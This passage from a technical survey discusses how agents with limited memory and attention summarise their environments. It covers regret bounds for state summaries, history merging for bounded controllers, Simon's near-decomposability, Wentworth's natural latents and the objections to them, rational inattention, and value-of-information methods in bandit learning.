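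The agent's long-run loss per step, compared with the best possible policy, is provably at most $4\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the distortion. In some environments even the best policy that uses the summary loses $\Delta$ per step, so the factor of 4 cannot be lowered below 1 for agents restricted to such policies. Earlier guarantees for related methods multiplied the distortion by a measure of how long it takes to assess a policy, which can be very large in a complex environment.

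The time the agent needs to approach this level depends on the number of summaries $S$, the number of actions $A$, and the averaging time $\tau$ of the best policy that uses the summary. When the distortion is zero, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the main part of the average loss over $T$ steps is

$$\frac{\sqrt{SA} + \tau}{T^{1/5}}$$

The number of states in the environment doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, so it can be infinite.

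The theorem holds even if the observations don't reveal the environment's state, the environment never resets, and the agent doesn't know how long it will run. But the sets of actions and observations must be finite, and the rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the summary, the action and the next observation. The averaging time $\tau$ must also be finite, meaning that from any history, the policy's average reward over $T$ steps must come within $\tau/T$ of the same long-run average. A city where the robot can fall into a canal and never get out violates this condition, because no later action can bring its average back up.

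The environment's complexity can therefore still matter, through the averaging time and especially the distortion. If every small summary of a city merges streets with very different values, the theorem allows a large loss. The theorem also doesn't help the designer find a good summary, since the update rule stays fixed while the agent learns.

The guarantee is also very weak in practice. With only two summaries and two actions, the full bound exceeds 1 until the agent has taken about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> steps, which would take more than a million years at a thousand steps a second. Rewards never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until then. The agent's planning horizon also grows slowly, reaching about 10 steps after 100,000 steps of experience and about 100 after ten billion. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds rarely predict actual performance, and they offer theirs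 for qualitative insight.

They also simulated the agent running a service station that serves one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always finishes in one step, while slow service is free but has a 50% chance of finishing at each step. The number of new customers depends on the slowest of the last dozen services. Always serving quickly earns $0.50 per step, the most any policy can earn, while always serving slowly earns about $0.09.

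The agent's summary recorded only whether a customer was present, but the agent eventually learned that its own choices affected later arrivals. Two simpler agents never switched from slow service. One assumed a fixed arrival rate. The other tried a little fast service, which didn't help because one slow service in the last dozen is enough to keep customers away. The successful agent used smoother schedules than the theorem's, under which improvement took far longer.

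The summary works because fast service is the best choice for a waiting customer whatever the station's reputation. In effect, it follows the coarsest rule in the table, and learning still succeeds here, unlike at the depot. The theorem doesn't explain this success. A station with a bad reputation loses roughly $50 of income while it serves the twelve customers needed to restore its reputation. The summary ignores reputation, so the distortion is about $50. The theorem then guarantees a loss of at most $200 per step, which is worthless when no policy can earn more than $0.50.

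### What a bounded controller can tell apart

In Dong's approach, the designer has to choose the summary. Nixon's 2026 preprint, *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, instead derives one from the agent's limits, by merging any two histories that no controller with a given amount of memory can tell apart. The classical Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, merges two strings of symbols if no continuation can separate them, which gives the smallest machine that recognises the language.

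Nixon's controllers have at most $m$ internal states and run for $T$ steps. Each controller produces a probability distribution over later observations, which may depend on the history it started from. The distance between two histories is the largest difference that any of these controllers can produce:

$$d(h,h') = \sup_{\pi} W_1\big(P^\pi(\text{future} \mid h),\ P^\pi(\text{future} \mid h')\big)$$

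Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average change to the observations that would turn one distribution into the other. Two histories merge if the distance between them is zero. Nixon proves that the resulting model is unique and is the smallest history-based model that preserves what every controller in the set would observe. A smaller set of controllers gives a coarser model, so an agent with less memory can treat more situations as the same.

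Whether a controller can act at random also affects which histories it can tell apart. Nixon constructs an example where two histories differ only in what follows a particular pair of different actions. A controller with one internal state and a fixed, deterministic rule must repeat the same action, so it never finds the difference. If it tosses a coin at each step, it tries that pair a quarter of the time. A controller with a clock can change its rule over time and find the difference without randomness. Nixon's main results use controllers of this kind.

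If the goal depends only on the agent's observations and actions, the merged model gives each of these controllers exactly the same expected score as the original. Other goals may depend on hidden facts. For these, Nixon gives a bound that also covers approximate merging, where histories merge if they are at most $\varepsilon$ apart:

$$|V - \tilde V| \leq L_R\, T\, \varepsilon$$

$V$ and $\tilde V$ are a controller's expected total rewards in the original and merged models. The constant $L_R$ limits how much the expected reward can differ between two histories per unit of difference in later observations.

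The bound is no use for the Tiger problem, a standard test of planning with incomplete information. A tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door or listen, which loses 1 point and gives an unreliable hint about where the tiger is. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Nixon sets $L_R$ at 110, the full range of rewards. With four steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound allows a loss of 44 points, but an agent that listens four times and never opens a door loses only 4. Nixon calls the bound vacuous here because the penalty depends on where the tiger is, not on what the agent observes.

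No finite value of $L_R$ is large enough. In the usual version of the problem, opening a door restarts the game, so what the agent hears afterwards doesn't depend on where the tiger was. A controller that immediately opens the left door gets the same future observations after every history, but its expected reward can differ by nearly 110 points, depending on whether the hints pointed to the left or the right. The ratio of the reward difference to the observation difference has no finite bound, because the observation difference is zero.

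In Nixon's experiments on small problems, exact merging caused no loss, even with Tiger's usual rewards. These results are less impressive than they look, because in Tiger with ten steps the only histories that merged were the complete ones, which had nothing left to observe. Exact merging reduced 2,047 histories to 1,024 classes: one for all 1,024 complete histories and one for each of the 1,023 unfinished histories. The same count holds for the small grid-navigation problems in the exact tests. Finding the best policy for Tiger took about twenty minutes with the merged model and about a second without it.

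Controllers that must repeat one action forever allow much more merging. They reduce the 2,047 Tiger histories to 56 classes, the number left after keeping only how many times the agent heard the tiger on each side and ignoring the order. In one grid problem, approximate merging reduced 85 histories to 4 classes with no loss of reward. Only histories of equal length could merge, and there were four possible lengths, so the model kept only the time. This didn't reduce the reward because the controllers in that test couldn't respond to observations anyway. Nixon presents the exact model mainly as a mathematical target rather than a practical method, and these results support that view.

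### One representation for many tasks

The right way to merge situations can differ between tasks, and an agent with limited capacity may have to use one representation for all of them. Turner, Arumugam and colleagues at Princeton studied when this causes conflict in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (2025). They begin with an agent in a corridor. If two rewards lie to the right, the agent can collect them by always moving right, but if they lie in opposite directions, it has to turn round, and its policy must encode 1 bit.

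An agent with less than 1 bit can take more than one action if it uses a noisy representation. If both directions are needed equally often, an agent with half a bit can move the right way about 89% of the time. Turner and colleagues write that an agent with less than 1 bit can take only one action and so must specialise, which is true only if its behaviour is deterministic. Their full model allows noisy representations.

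In that model, an agent starts in the middle of a 3 × 3 grid, and a reward appears in one of two other squares. The agent's state includes the reward's location, but the agent has to encode its state and position through a channel with limited capacity. It tries to imitate the best policy as closely as possible, and Turner and colleagues compute the best encoding with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. They define a task's complexity as the fewest bits needed to imitate the best policy perfectly.

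The task with rewards in opposite corners was the most complex, because the two goals required conflicting moves and several steps. At low capacity, the agent's movements in it approached a random walk. But complexity alone didn't determine how much low capacity hurt performance. With rewards at opposite edges, 1 bit was nearly enough for perfect behaviour, since the agent mainly had to choose between up and down. Below 1 bit, performance collapsed to a level worse than in the more complex task with rewards in adjacent corners, where both rewards lie on the same side of the grid and a move towards that side helps with both.

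Limited capacity made the agent specialise only when one goal was easier to reach or appeared more often. With one reward at an edge and the other in a corner, the agent favoured the edge, which was closer, and favoured it even more strongly when the edge reward appeared 70% of the time. When neither goal had an advantage, the agent spread its efforts between them, which Turner and colleagues call a coverall strategy.

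Some of this spreading comes from scoring the agent on imitation rather than reward. Suppose one of two goals is present 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent gets only one attempt with no information about which is present. The closest imitation of the best policy goes to the more likely goal 70% of the time and succeeds 58% of the time. An agent that maximised reward would always go to the more likely goal and succeed 70% of the time. In the grid, however, an agent that misses can try again, so varying its moves can also increase its reward.

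Turner and colleagues prove a loose bound on how much value an agent loses at a given capacity. If a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless the average imitation error is below about 0.03 bits. The simulations are better evidence for the paper's conclusions than the bound, though the simulations cover only six small tasks. Turner and colleagues also mention that some mosquitoes specialise in biting humans while a generalist species feeds on cows, birds and lizards. Their model is consistent with the idea that humans are an unusually rewarding target, but they didn't test it on mosquitoes.

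Tasks can compete for capacity even when they don't require conflicting actions. Suppose the robot delivers parcels, so it needs to know whether a street is open, and also inspects street lamps, so it needs to know whether a lamp is broken. If the two facts are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, either job alone requires 1 bit, but a representation that serves both requires 2. A robot that can store only 1 bit can still do either job if it learns which one it has before it looks. If it learns only afterwards, like the regulator in Wentworth's more demanding theorem, it can't reliably do whichever job it gets.

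## Why the world allows short summaries

The robot struggled with its two jobs because the jobs depended on unrelated facts. If every fact in a city were independent of the others and mattered to every job, a small agent would do badly at nearly everything. Small agents often do well, partly because most things in their environment interact strongly with a few neighbours and weakly with everything else. Most details about a thing also fade before they affect anything far away.

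### Strong links inside, weak links between

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. Its example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions between cubicles within a room insulate badly. At first, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

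Suppose that temperature differences within a room halve every ten minutes and differences between rooms halve every day. After two hours, a 10-degree difference between two cubicles in the same room has shrunk to about 0.002 degrees, while a 10-degree difference between rooms is still 9.4 degrees. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how heat will move around the building, so a building with ten rooms of ten cubicles needs 10 readings instead of 100.

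In general, Simon wrote, each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the other parts only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature. This also reduces the number of interactions an agent has to know about. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs, but ten groups of ten have only 450 pairs inside the groups and 45 pairs of groups. Simon's "empty world hypothesis" is that most things are only weakly connected to most others.

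Nearly decomposable systems are common, even though they are a tiny share of all conceivable systems. To explain why, Simon offered a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces whenever the phone interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption ruins only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Simon undercounted Hora's work. Evolution should likewise reach complex forms much faster through stable intermediate ones, which leaves organisms made of parts within parts.

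Simon also saw that the evidence could be biased. People may fail to notice or understand complex systems that lack this structure, because analysing them would take too much memory and computation. He thought the evolutionary explanation was at least half the truth and left the rest open.

### The telephone theorem

Wentworth has a similar picture of abstraction. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he described abstraction as mostly a matter of how the world is structured, in chunks whose parts interact mainly with each other. His telephone theorem concerns what information one chunk can carry about a distant one.

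In the game of Telephone, each player whispers a message to the next. Call the original message $M_0$ and the later versions $M_1, M_2$ and so on, where each version depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The mutual information between $M_0$ and $M_n$ can't rise from one step to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it must settle at some limit. The theorem is that any information left in the limit is carried by quantities that stay the same from step to step:

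$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) \quad \text{with probability approaching 1}$$

To see why, let $f_n(M_n)$ be the probabilities that a listener who hears $M_n$ should assign to each possible original message. If a step loses no information about the original, listeners before and after it must assign the same probabilities, so those probabilities are the conserved quantity.

Suppose the message is ten random bits. At each step, nine of them each have a 10% chance of flipping, and the tenth never flips.

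| Steps | Information left in the nine noisy bits | Information left in the tenth bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.78 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2.88 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 0.71 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.075 bits | 1 bit |
| 20 | 0.0009 bits | 1 bit |

After twenty steps, each noisy bit is right just 50.6% of the time, so an agent that stores only the tenth bit knows nearly everything it could have learned about the original. A sealed box of gas is similar. Collisions soon scramble the positions and speeds of the molecules, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume persist, so these few quantities are enough for long-range predictions.

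A conserved quantity can survive even if every individual copy is noisy. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, with a typical error of 1 mm each, then throws the original away, cuts two new pieces to match each copy, and repeats the process. Along any single line of copies, the typical error grows to 10 mm after a hundred rounds. But the typical error in the average length of all the strings in a round never exceeds 1 mm, because each round adds twice as many independent errors as the last, and they increasingly cancel out.

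The theorem is close to a tautology, since information that is never lost must be conserved. It is useful because it turns a search for long-range information into a search for conserved quantities. But it gives no rate of loss. If the nine bits each had a 0.1% chance of flipping at each step, they would still carry 7.7 bits after twenty steps, and an agent at that distance would lose a lot by ignoring them. Each $M_n$ must also include every route by which information could travel. If the first player writes the message down and shows it to the last, every $M_n$ must include the paper.

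### From shared predictions to shared concepts

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is more ambitious. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that fairly small summaries capture the information relevant for prediction, and that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them. The claim about convergence is more contentious, because two agents can predict the same observations equally well while explaining them with completely different hidden variables.

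Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's hidden variable must be recoverable from another's. Suppose two cameras watch a lifting bridge from opposite banks, and call what they see $X_1$ and $X_2$. A hidden variable, or latent, $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent
- redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone

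If each camera clearly shows whether the bridge is up, and everything else the cameras see is unrelated, then "the bridge is up" is a natural latent. A second agent might explain the match between the cameras with another variable, such as a detailed account of the ships on the river. If that variable also makes the two views independent, it must determine whether the bridge is up.

Given the second agent's variable, the two views are independent, so whatever an observer works out from the first view is independent of whatever they work out from the second. But the observer gets the same answer about the bridge from either view. An answer can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it is certain, so the second agent's variable must already determine the answer.

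Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. The second agent could use the whole first view as its variable, or the whole second view, because either one trivially makes the two views independent. A concept that is recoverable from every such variable must therefore be recoverable from each view alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Both results tolerate some error. If mediation by the second agent's variable fails by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and each view leaves up to $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about the latent, that variable leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about the latent. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had more heads or tails,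 so the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

The guarantee can also be nearly useless. If the bridge is up half the time and each camera gives one reading that is right 90% of the time, a single reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The bound is then 0.94 bits, almost the variable's full entropy of 1 bit. If each camera takes eleven independent readings, the bound falls to about 0.003 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping because their bound gets worse as the number of separate observables grows. They would treat 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two batches of 500.

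Some pairs of observables have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity always takes the same value in both and accounts for everything they share. Temperature comes close for well-separated chunks of gas in equilibrium, because any one chunk is enough to estimate it precisely and chaos makes the remaining details nearly independent. The number three is harder to treat as a natural latent, because you can't tell from any one of three parcels in a van how many there are.

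The theorems assume that the agents already make the same predictions about the two observables, agree on where one observable ends and the other begins, and use variables that fully explain the link between them. They don't show that an agent will learn such a variable. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents with limited bandwidth will tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables. They offer this as an intuition, so it is still a conjecture that different minds will converge.

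### Objections to the programme

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a detailed critique of Wentworth's earlier work. They objected that his theorems dealt with infinite limits, although people use abstractions in finite situations. They also objected that the theorems identified which information an abstraction contains but didn't describe how an agent would encode it. Wentworth agreed with both points and acknowledged that several of his main claims lacked theoretical support.

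Nate Soares of MIRI pressed the first objection hardest. He examined a theorem about what information survives when each variable is repeatedly resampled given all the others. Wentworth confirmed that the theorem requires infinitely many variables, and that its result in the infinite case can differ from what larger and larger finite cases approach. Soares replied that there are only finitely many windows, so the theorem couldn't explain the concept of a window. He still liked the aim and thought someone could plausibly repair the result.

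The 2025 theorems don't repair that result, but they apply to two ordinary observables and give an explicit error bound. This largely answers the objection about infinite limits for natural latents. Encoding is still an open problem.

Another objection, which Wentworth disagreed with, is that the answer depends on how the analyst divides the world into variables. Suppose the world consists of three independent coin tosses. If one observable contains the first and second tosses and the other contains the first and third, the first toss is a natural latent. If instead one observable contains only the first toss and the other contains the second and third, they share nothing, so there is no concept to find.

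Wentworth argued that physics supplies a preferred way to divide the world into variables. Things act directly only on their neighbours, so variables that mix distant patches of space make little sense. His critics weren't convinced, since a physicist may reasonably describe a swarm of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's position relative to it, which are variables that mix the whole swarm. The 2025 paper assumes agreement about the division, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Locality seems a good reason to expect agents with similar senses to divide the world in similar ways, but a much weaker one for agents whose senses have little in common.

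Chan, Lang and Jenner also complained that there had been few experiments, even though Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mostly empirical. Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on neural networks that read handwritten digits, and that he cared more about finding the right theory quickly than about producing evidence to persuade others. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the topic. The hypothesis is also hard to refute as long as it claims only that "many" or "most" cognitive systems share concepts, because its defenders can treat any two systems that don't as exceptions.

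### Summaries that are good enough to act on

A summary can preserve everything that lasts and still omit what an agent needs. If the robot is only one step from the source and its next delivery depends on one of the nine noisy bits, the tenth bit doesn't help. A small agent also needs an environment where actions that work in one situation tend to work in similar ones.

Thane Ruthenis's central assumption in *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* is that the more similar two situations are, the more likely an action that is near-optimal in one is to be near-optimal in the other. An action is near-optimal if it leaves the agent able to obtain at least a chosen fraction of the future value available to it. Under this assumption, an agent can get by with a table of stored cases, finding the closest match and copying its action.

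The table works only if it has a case close enough to each situation the agent meets. Three relevant features with ten levels each have 1,000 possible combinations, and six have a million. Ruthenis argues that once memory is too small to hold enough cases, training or evolution will favour agents that infer the state of the environment and compute a response to it. This argument is a sketch rather than a theorem, and Ruthenis admits that the exact condition is too unwieldy to calculate in practice.

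The assumption also depends on choosing the right measure of similarity. Ruthenis points out that randomly shuffling all the galaxies beyond the Solar System would be a vast physical change but would hardly affect what an agent on Earth should do. A barrier across a street would affect what the delivery robot should do far more.

### Environments that resist summary

Chaos prevents a short summary from predicting a system's exact state far ahead, but it can make long-run averages predictable. Take a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and at each step double it and drop the whole-number part. This shifts every digit one place to the left. Whether the number will be in the upper half of the range after fifty steps depends entirely on its 51st digit, which can't be inferred from the first fifty. An agent that records twenty digits can forecast at most nineteen steps ahead, and each extra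 step requires another digit. But if the starting number is random, an agent that records no digits can still predict that the number will spend about half its time in the upper half.

Soares made the same point about the velocity of a single molecule in a gas. An agent that knows the average energy can state how likely the molecule is to have each velocity after a long time. A much more intelligent agent can do no better unless it knows the starting conditions almost perfectly and has enough computing power to simulate every collision.

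Chaos also threatens near-decomposability. *Simon on complexity* (2013) notes that Simon's 1962 paper didn't deal with causal non-linearity, where effects aren't proportional to their causes, and that this is a problem for his view. Suppose one part of a system disturbs a second part by a millionth of the second part's normal range. If the disturbance doubles at each step, it will be as large as the whole range after about twenty steps. The link between the parts is still weak, but ignoring it no longer gives a good forecast.

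Opponents cause a different problem, because they can seek out whatever an agent ignores. Suppose a robot treats 100 situations as one, and its usual action is ideal in 99 of them but loses 100 points in the other. If the situations are equally likely, the robot loses an average of 1 point, which may be well worth the memory it saves. An opponent who knows the summary and can choose the situation will make the robot lose 100 points every time. The robot could reduce the average loss to 1 point again by choosing secretly and at random among 100 such summaries, each of which fails in a different situation, but it would then have to store all 100 summaries or a way of generating them.

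Secrets can be hard to summarize even without an active opponent. Simon observed that a structure with no redundancy is its own simplest description, and he illustrated the effect on search with a safe. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, or 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve each dial independently and open the safe in about 500 attempts.

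Without clicks, a safe with nine correct dials stays shut and gives no sign that any of them are correct. An owner who forgets one dial may have to try 100 combinations, or ten billion after forgetting five. As with the 50-bit password that opened a million-bit channel, the agent needs the whole code. But the code is only about 66 bits, so even a very small agent can open the safe if someone tells it the combination.

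## Choosing what to attend to

An agent with a limited observation channel has to choose which variables to observe, which is called selective attention. A dispatcher can tell a robot the combination of a safe in about 66 bits, but the robot will miss it if its radio is tuned to the traffic channel at the time. Selective attention determines what enters the channel, whereas compression works on what has already entered. If the robot points its camera north, it can store the picture in a megabyte or in a single bit, but neither version shows the street to the south.

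An agent with enough memory can wait to compress a picture until it knows its next task. But it has to choose where to look before then, because the street to the south may change while the agent is facing north.

### Rational inattention

Economists study this choice through the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims founded. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), he let a person's actions depend on observations only through a channel of finite capacity, and showed that this limit can affect behaviour much as a cost of changing one's actions does. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) states the hypothesis more fully: among all signals that carry no more than a given number of bits, the decision-maker receives the one most valuable for the decision at hand. For example, a manager setting a price could look up almost anything, but she is limited by how much she can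 attend to.

The theory treats attention and compression alike because it counts only the bits that link the state of the world to the action, regardless of where the agent lost the rest. This suits a manager with internet access better than a robot with one camera. Csaky accounts separately for the resources an agent uses to observe, compute and remember, and so can distinguish a robot that never looked from one that looked and forgot. Csaky also predicts that an agent will do better if it can shift a fixed budget between observing, acting and deliberating as circumstances change, but has no results on this yet.

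In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) worked out how people should choose among options when each bit of information they gather reduces their payoff. They should follow the information-priced choice rule, with their own overall choice frequencies as the default. This rule generalizes the logit, the formula economists commonly use to predict choices such as bus or train. One older derivation of the logit assumed that people misjudge each option by a random amount with a particular distribution, but there was no clear reason for that distribution. In Matějka and McKay's derivation, the randomness comes from people's decision to stop investigating.

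The new derivation also fixes an old problem with the standard logit. Suppose a commuter likes the bus and the train equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. The standard logit predicts that the commuter will take each of the three a third of the time, though the second bus gives no reason to take the train less often. A rationally inattentive commuter knows in advance that the two buses are equally good, ignores the duplicate, and still takes the train half the time.

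### Dividing bits between two variables

Suppose the robot has to promise arrival times to two customers. The delay typically varies by 4 minutes on the way to the first and by 1 minute on the way to the second, so the variances are 16 and 1. The delays are independent and normally distributed, and the robot's loss on each promise is the square of its error. The rate-distortion function for such quantities implies that each half bit the robot uses to encode a delay halves the remaining squared error. The best way to divide the bits is as follows.

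| Bits available | Bits on the first delay | Bits on the second delay | Total squared error | Total with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 2.125 |

The first half bit would reduce the error by 8 if used on the first delay, but by only 0.5 if used on the second. The next three half bits would reduce the first delay's error by 4, 2 and 1. After 2 bits both errors are 1, and the robot should divide any further bits equally between the two delays.

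With 1 bit available, the second delay gets no attention because moving any to it would increase the total error. Moving a very small amount would reduce the second delay's error at a rate of about 1.4 per bit, but would raise the first delay's error, which is still 4, at about 5.5 per bit. Engineers call the general rule reverse water-filling. As Bhandari describes it, there is a common level of error, and any variable whose variance is already below that level gets no bits. The level falls as capacity rises.

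Each variance has to be weighted by how much errors matter. If errors on the second promise counted 20 times as much as errors on the first, its weighted variance would be 20, compared with 16 for the first, and it would get bits first.

A different goal can also change what the robot should observe. Suppose both delays occur on one trip and the customer cares only about the total. Using 1 bit on the first delay still leaves an error of 5. If the robot can observe the total directly, for example by asking another robot that has just made the trip, 1 bit reduces the total's variance from 17 to 4.25. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in their review *Rational Inattention*, similarly describe an investor who follows one combination of asset prices and buys or sells the whole portfolio accordingly.

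With 1 bit, the robot adjusts its promise to the first customer by three quarters of any change in the delay, on average, and doesn't adjust its promise to the second at all. A robot with perfect information would respond fully to both delays. Maćkowiak and colleagues report the same pattern in models where firms respond more strongly to changes in their own circumstances than to changes in the whole economy, because their own circumstances are more volatile.

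These results depend on the bell-shaped delays and the squared error. Sims (2005) complained in *Rational Inattention: A Research Agenda* that economists had often assumed bell-shaped uncertainty where they couldn't justify it as optimal. In other problems, the best response to limited attention may be to use only a few actions. For example, a shop that could charge any price might alternate between a regular price and a sale price. Reaching the total of 5 also requires the right kind of channel. A noisy sensor can do it in one reading, but a single yes-or-no answer about whether the first delay is longer than average leaves a total of about 6.8.

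Sims originally gave the agent a fixed number of bits, while many later models instead penalize it for each bit it uses. If a third volatile delay appears, a robot with fixed capacity has to take bits away from the first delay to follow the new one, whereas a robot penalized per bit can use more bits and accept a larger penalty.

### What a look is worth

In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, gave a way to decide whether a particular observation is worth making. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after the observation, minus the expected utility of choosing without it:

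$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_O\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid O]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Suppose the robot can cross the lifting bridge, which takes 10 minutes when the bridge is down and 30 when it is up, or take a detour that always takes 18. The bridge is up a third of the time. Without looking, the robot should head for the bridge, which takes 16.7 minutes on average. If it checks first and takes the detour when the bridge is up, the average falls to 12.7. Checking saves 4 minutes on average, so the robot should skip it if checking takes longer than that.

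If the detour takes 35 minutes, the robot should cross by the bridge whatever the result, so the same check is worth nothing even though it still provides 0.92 bits.

Valuing observations one at a time can lead an agent to ignore decisive information. Suppose a junction has two lamps, each independently equally likely to be red or green. The left gate is open if their colours match, and the right gate is open if they differ. Seeing both lamps identifies the open gate, but seeing only one leaves the two gates equally likely to be open. The first observation therefore has no value by itself, so an agent that makes an observation only when that observation alone would improve its choice will never look at either lamp.

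Agents also learn by acting. If a street is permanently open or closed, the robot finds out which the first time it drives there and can use the answer on every later trip. So it may be worth trying a street that looks slightly worse today. But a city has too many streets to try them all, so the robot also has to choose which ones to learn about.

### Learning a simpler target

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, built an agent that chooses for itself what to learn. They tested it on bandit problems, named after slot machines, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, each with an unknown average reward.

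In Thompson sampling, a standard method, the agent draws one possible environment from its current beliefs, picks the arm that would be best in it, updates its beliefs, and repeats. The agent is looking for the single best arm, so when there are very many arms it keeps trying new ones. With 250 equally promising arms, identifying the best takes nearly 8 bits, but an agent that would accept any of the top 25 needs only about 3.3 bits. If the arms' average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, settling for one of the top 25 gives up about 0.05 of reward per step.

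Earlier work had the designer specify what was good enough. Arumugam and Van Roy's agent works it out anew before each action, by finding the target action $\tilde A$ that minimises

$$I(\mathcal{E};\tilde A) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[(r^* - r(\tilde A))^2\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the unknown environment, $r^*$ is the best arm's average reward and $r(\tilde A)$ is the target's. The first term is the amount the agent would have to learn to identify the target, and the second is how far the target falls short of the best. The designer chooses only $\beta$. At each step, the agent:

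1. draws a set of possible environments from its current beliefs (64 in the experiments)
2. uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find how likely each arm should be to be the target in each of them
3. picks one of these environments at random and draws an arm from its probabilities
4. observes the reward and updates its beliefs.

Arumugam and Van Roy prove a limit on regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with always picking the best arm. Over $T$ steps, with $\beta = T/\Gamma$,

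$$\text{regret} \leq 2\sqrt{\Gamma\, T\, I(\mathcal{E};\tilde A)} + 2T\epsilon$$

$\Gamma$ is an upper limit on the squared regret the agent incurs per unit of information gained, and $\epsilon$ is the target's typical shortfall. The limit holds for every target at once, even though the agent keeps changing its target. If the agent has four times as long, the first term doubles but the second quadruples, so simple targets give the better guarantee when time is short.

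The experiments used up to 250 arms. The agent picked almost at random when $\beta$ was very small and behaved like Thompson sampling when it was very large. With values in between, it often settled early on a good enough arm. Surprisingly, some values led it to the best arm with less regret than Thompson sampling. Arumugam and Van Roy's explanation is that a target can tolerate some error and still rule out the second-best arm, so that target leads to the same final choice but takes less information to learn. In another test with 50 arms, the agent adjusted $\beta$ as it learned, which helped considerably when rewards were all-or-nothing and slightly when they followed a bell curve.

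The results come from ten random runs per setting, and someone must still find a suitable $\beta$. The method also needs less experience but more computation, because the agent may run up to 100 rounds of Blahut–Arimoto before each pull of an arm. This is useful where trials are slow and computers are fast, but not for an agent limited by its planning speed. Actions in these problems also have no delayed consequences, whereas a robot that turns into a one-way street restricts where it can go next.

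Arumugam and Van Roy suggested combining their method with better strategies for gathering information, which they studied in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021). *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it.

### Counting red balls

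Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested several predictions of rational inattention theory on students in New York. Each subject saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and chose between options whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so subjects could have counted the balls and been right every time, but very few did.

The first experiment, with 28 subjects, tested Matějka and McKay's prediction that adding a new option can make people more likely to choose an old one. The screen held either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Subjects earned points that raised their chance of winning $20. Option A always paid 50 points. Option B paid 30 or 40 points if there were 49 red balls, and 52 or 55 if there were 51. Counting the balls could add at most 5 points, so it was hardly worth the effort. Dean and Neligh then added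 option C, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. That made counting worthwhile, and subjects who counted 51 red balls now had a reason to choose B.

When there were 51 red balls, B's share of choices rose from 28.3% without C to 55.6% with it. Adding C could not have raised B's share if people's tastes varied randomly, or if they always saw the screen equally well. The test had to change the options because, for any one set of prior beliefs, rational inattention can reproduce the choices of any standard model of random tastes, given a suitable cost of information, as Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*.

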